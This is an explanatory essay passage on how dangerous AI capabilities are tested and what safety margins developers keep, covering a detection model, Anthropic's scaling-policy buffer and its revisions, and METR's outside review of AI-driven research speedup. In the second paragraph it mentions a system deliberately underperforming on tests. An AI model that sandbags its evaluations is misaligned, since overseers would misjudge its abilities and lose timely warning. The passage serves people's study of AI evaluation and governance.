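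Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level help. If the hardest test is one doubling above the threshold and k is 1, the chance of detection never rises above 63%, however capable the system becomes. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the money between tests close to the estimated current level and tests for more severe dangers. They expect uncertainty about how fast AI will progress to be an obstacle, along with competition between developers, which may discourage spending on tests or stop anyone from acting on the results.

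The model leaves out several ways real tests fail. It ranks dangers in a single order, but a system may be strong at hacking and weak at biology. It treats detection at different levels as independent, but a poor scaffold or a system that deliberately underperforms could spoil every test at once. It also assumes that tests never overstate danger. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is hard to estimate in such a young field. The formula is therefore better for comparing two testing plans than for predicting a delay in months, and the values of k in the table are only illustrations.

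### What happened to Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic was one of the first companies to write a margin into its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Frameworks like this have since influenced laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

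The first policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that the tests should give enough warning to cover a sixfold increase in effective training compute. By Ho and colleagues' formulas, six times as much training compute makes time horizons about three times as long. The buffer was therefore close to the margin that tests every six months would need at the current pace.

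Anthropic didn't fully carry this out. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's version history that a review of the first year found one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict with its methods how much a larger model would gain. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed elicitation, and noted the problem with the buffer in the new policy.

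A longer interval can be safer if it makes the tests much better. At a seven-month doubling time, moving from three months to six raises the necessary margin from 1.3 to 1.8, so six months is safer if rushed tests would understate ability by an additional factor of more than 1.3. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that factor rises to 1.8, so the argument for six months has weakened as progress has sped up.

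Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July.

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Tests every 3 months | A report on overall risk every 3 to 6 months |
| Margin | Sixfold increase in scale | No number, but a forecast can trigger the threshold for automated AI research |
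| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | A commitment to delay in limited circumstances, such as a clear lead over competitors |

Between regular reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

The new threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. The company has to "observe or expect" this doubling, so it can declare the threshold met before any model has shown the ability.

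Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If better methods and larger computers together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the threshold requires a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling each researcher's productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

The policy no longer fixes in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers who reach a threshold make a strong argument for safety, which puts the burden of proof on them when tests are inconclusive. But Anthropic says this recommendation is for the whole industry and that it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself mainly commits to assessing the risk and publishing its reasoning, as it did in February 2026 when it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

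The sixfold buffer was easy for outsiders to check, and Anthropic fell short of it within a year. The current wording lets Anthropic respond to more kinds of evidence, including forecasts, but outsiders can't tell how large a margin it leaves.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 report put the AI speedup of its research below the new twofold threshold, but with reduced confidence, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller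 than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so readers of the public version could easily have thought the company had more margin than it did.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's previous report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it could automate all of it.

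METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its review of the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

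The team found a roughly twofold speedup on well-specified tasks. Benchmark scores alone could not have settled whether the threshold of two had been reached. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

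The acceleration would have been even harder to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz argues that public models' scores fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

METR relied on internal evidence to go beyond the scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop AI faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

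This was better evidence than the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic relied on in February. The reviewers came from outside the company, saw data as well as opinions, and explained where they were unsure. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast. But readers have to take largely on trust METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, because Anthropic removed the reasons for believing that AI was the main cause.

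Those who trust the finding have reason to doubt any margin that assumes a constant pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a twofold speedup in AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, achieving that improvement through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find, which led Cotra to a rough figure of tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold, though such self-reports are poor evidence.

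If better AI keeps speeding up AI development, the doubling time will shrink between one round of tests and the next. A 3.2-fold margin that would last six months at a steady pace would last three months if progress became twice as fast just after the first test.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 10 November, but based it on its expectations of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the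 research is heading.

Here the word "expect" allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast when the tests of its latest model were inconclusive. It is less clear whether Anthropic acted early. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the declaration came almost four months late, slightly longer than time horizons were taking to double.

### The price of a wide margin

A wide margin will sometimes delay a model that would have done no harm. In the Active Site trial, for example, few beginners completed the laboratory work even with AI. A developer that had withheld the models because they scored high on virology questions would have given up their benefits, possibly without preventing any harm, although the trial was too small to settle that.

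A developer can accept more false alarms when its response to them costs less. Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above 1%, so the developer could accept dozens of false alarms for each real one. If the response is instead a halt that costs $5 billion and would prevent the same harm, the chance has to be above 50%. A developer could therefore use several triggers, with a low one for more frequent tests and closer monitoring and a higher one for a halt. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or easier thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. However, nobody can estimate the chance or size of a catastrophe nearly as well as the cost of a delay.

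Anthropic also objects that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This objection is persuasive when safeguards are expensive and competitors are close behind. But it gives every developer the same reason to continue, including those whose own tests show danger.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require all developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the tests show unacceptable danger or the assumptions don't hold with very high probability. They also say that several of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so a strict regulator would have to halt the most advanced work now. Whether people see this as a reason to reject the rule or as the rule working properly will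 depend on how close they think the danger is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. But he argues for slowing down through laws that would put independent evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

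Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release gives the company more time to prepare for misuse by outsiders. It does much less to reduce the danger METR examined, because a company can speed up its own research with models it never releases.
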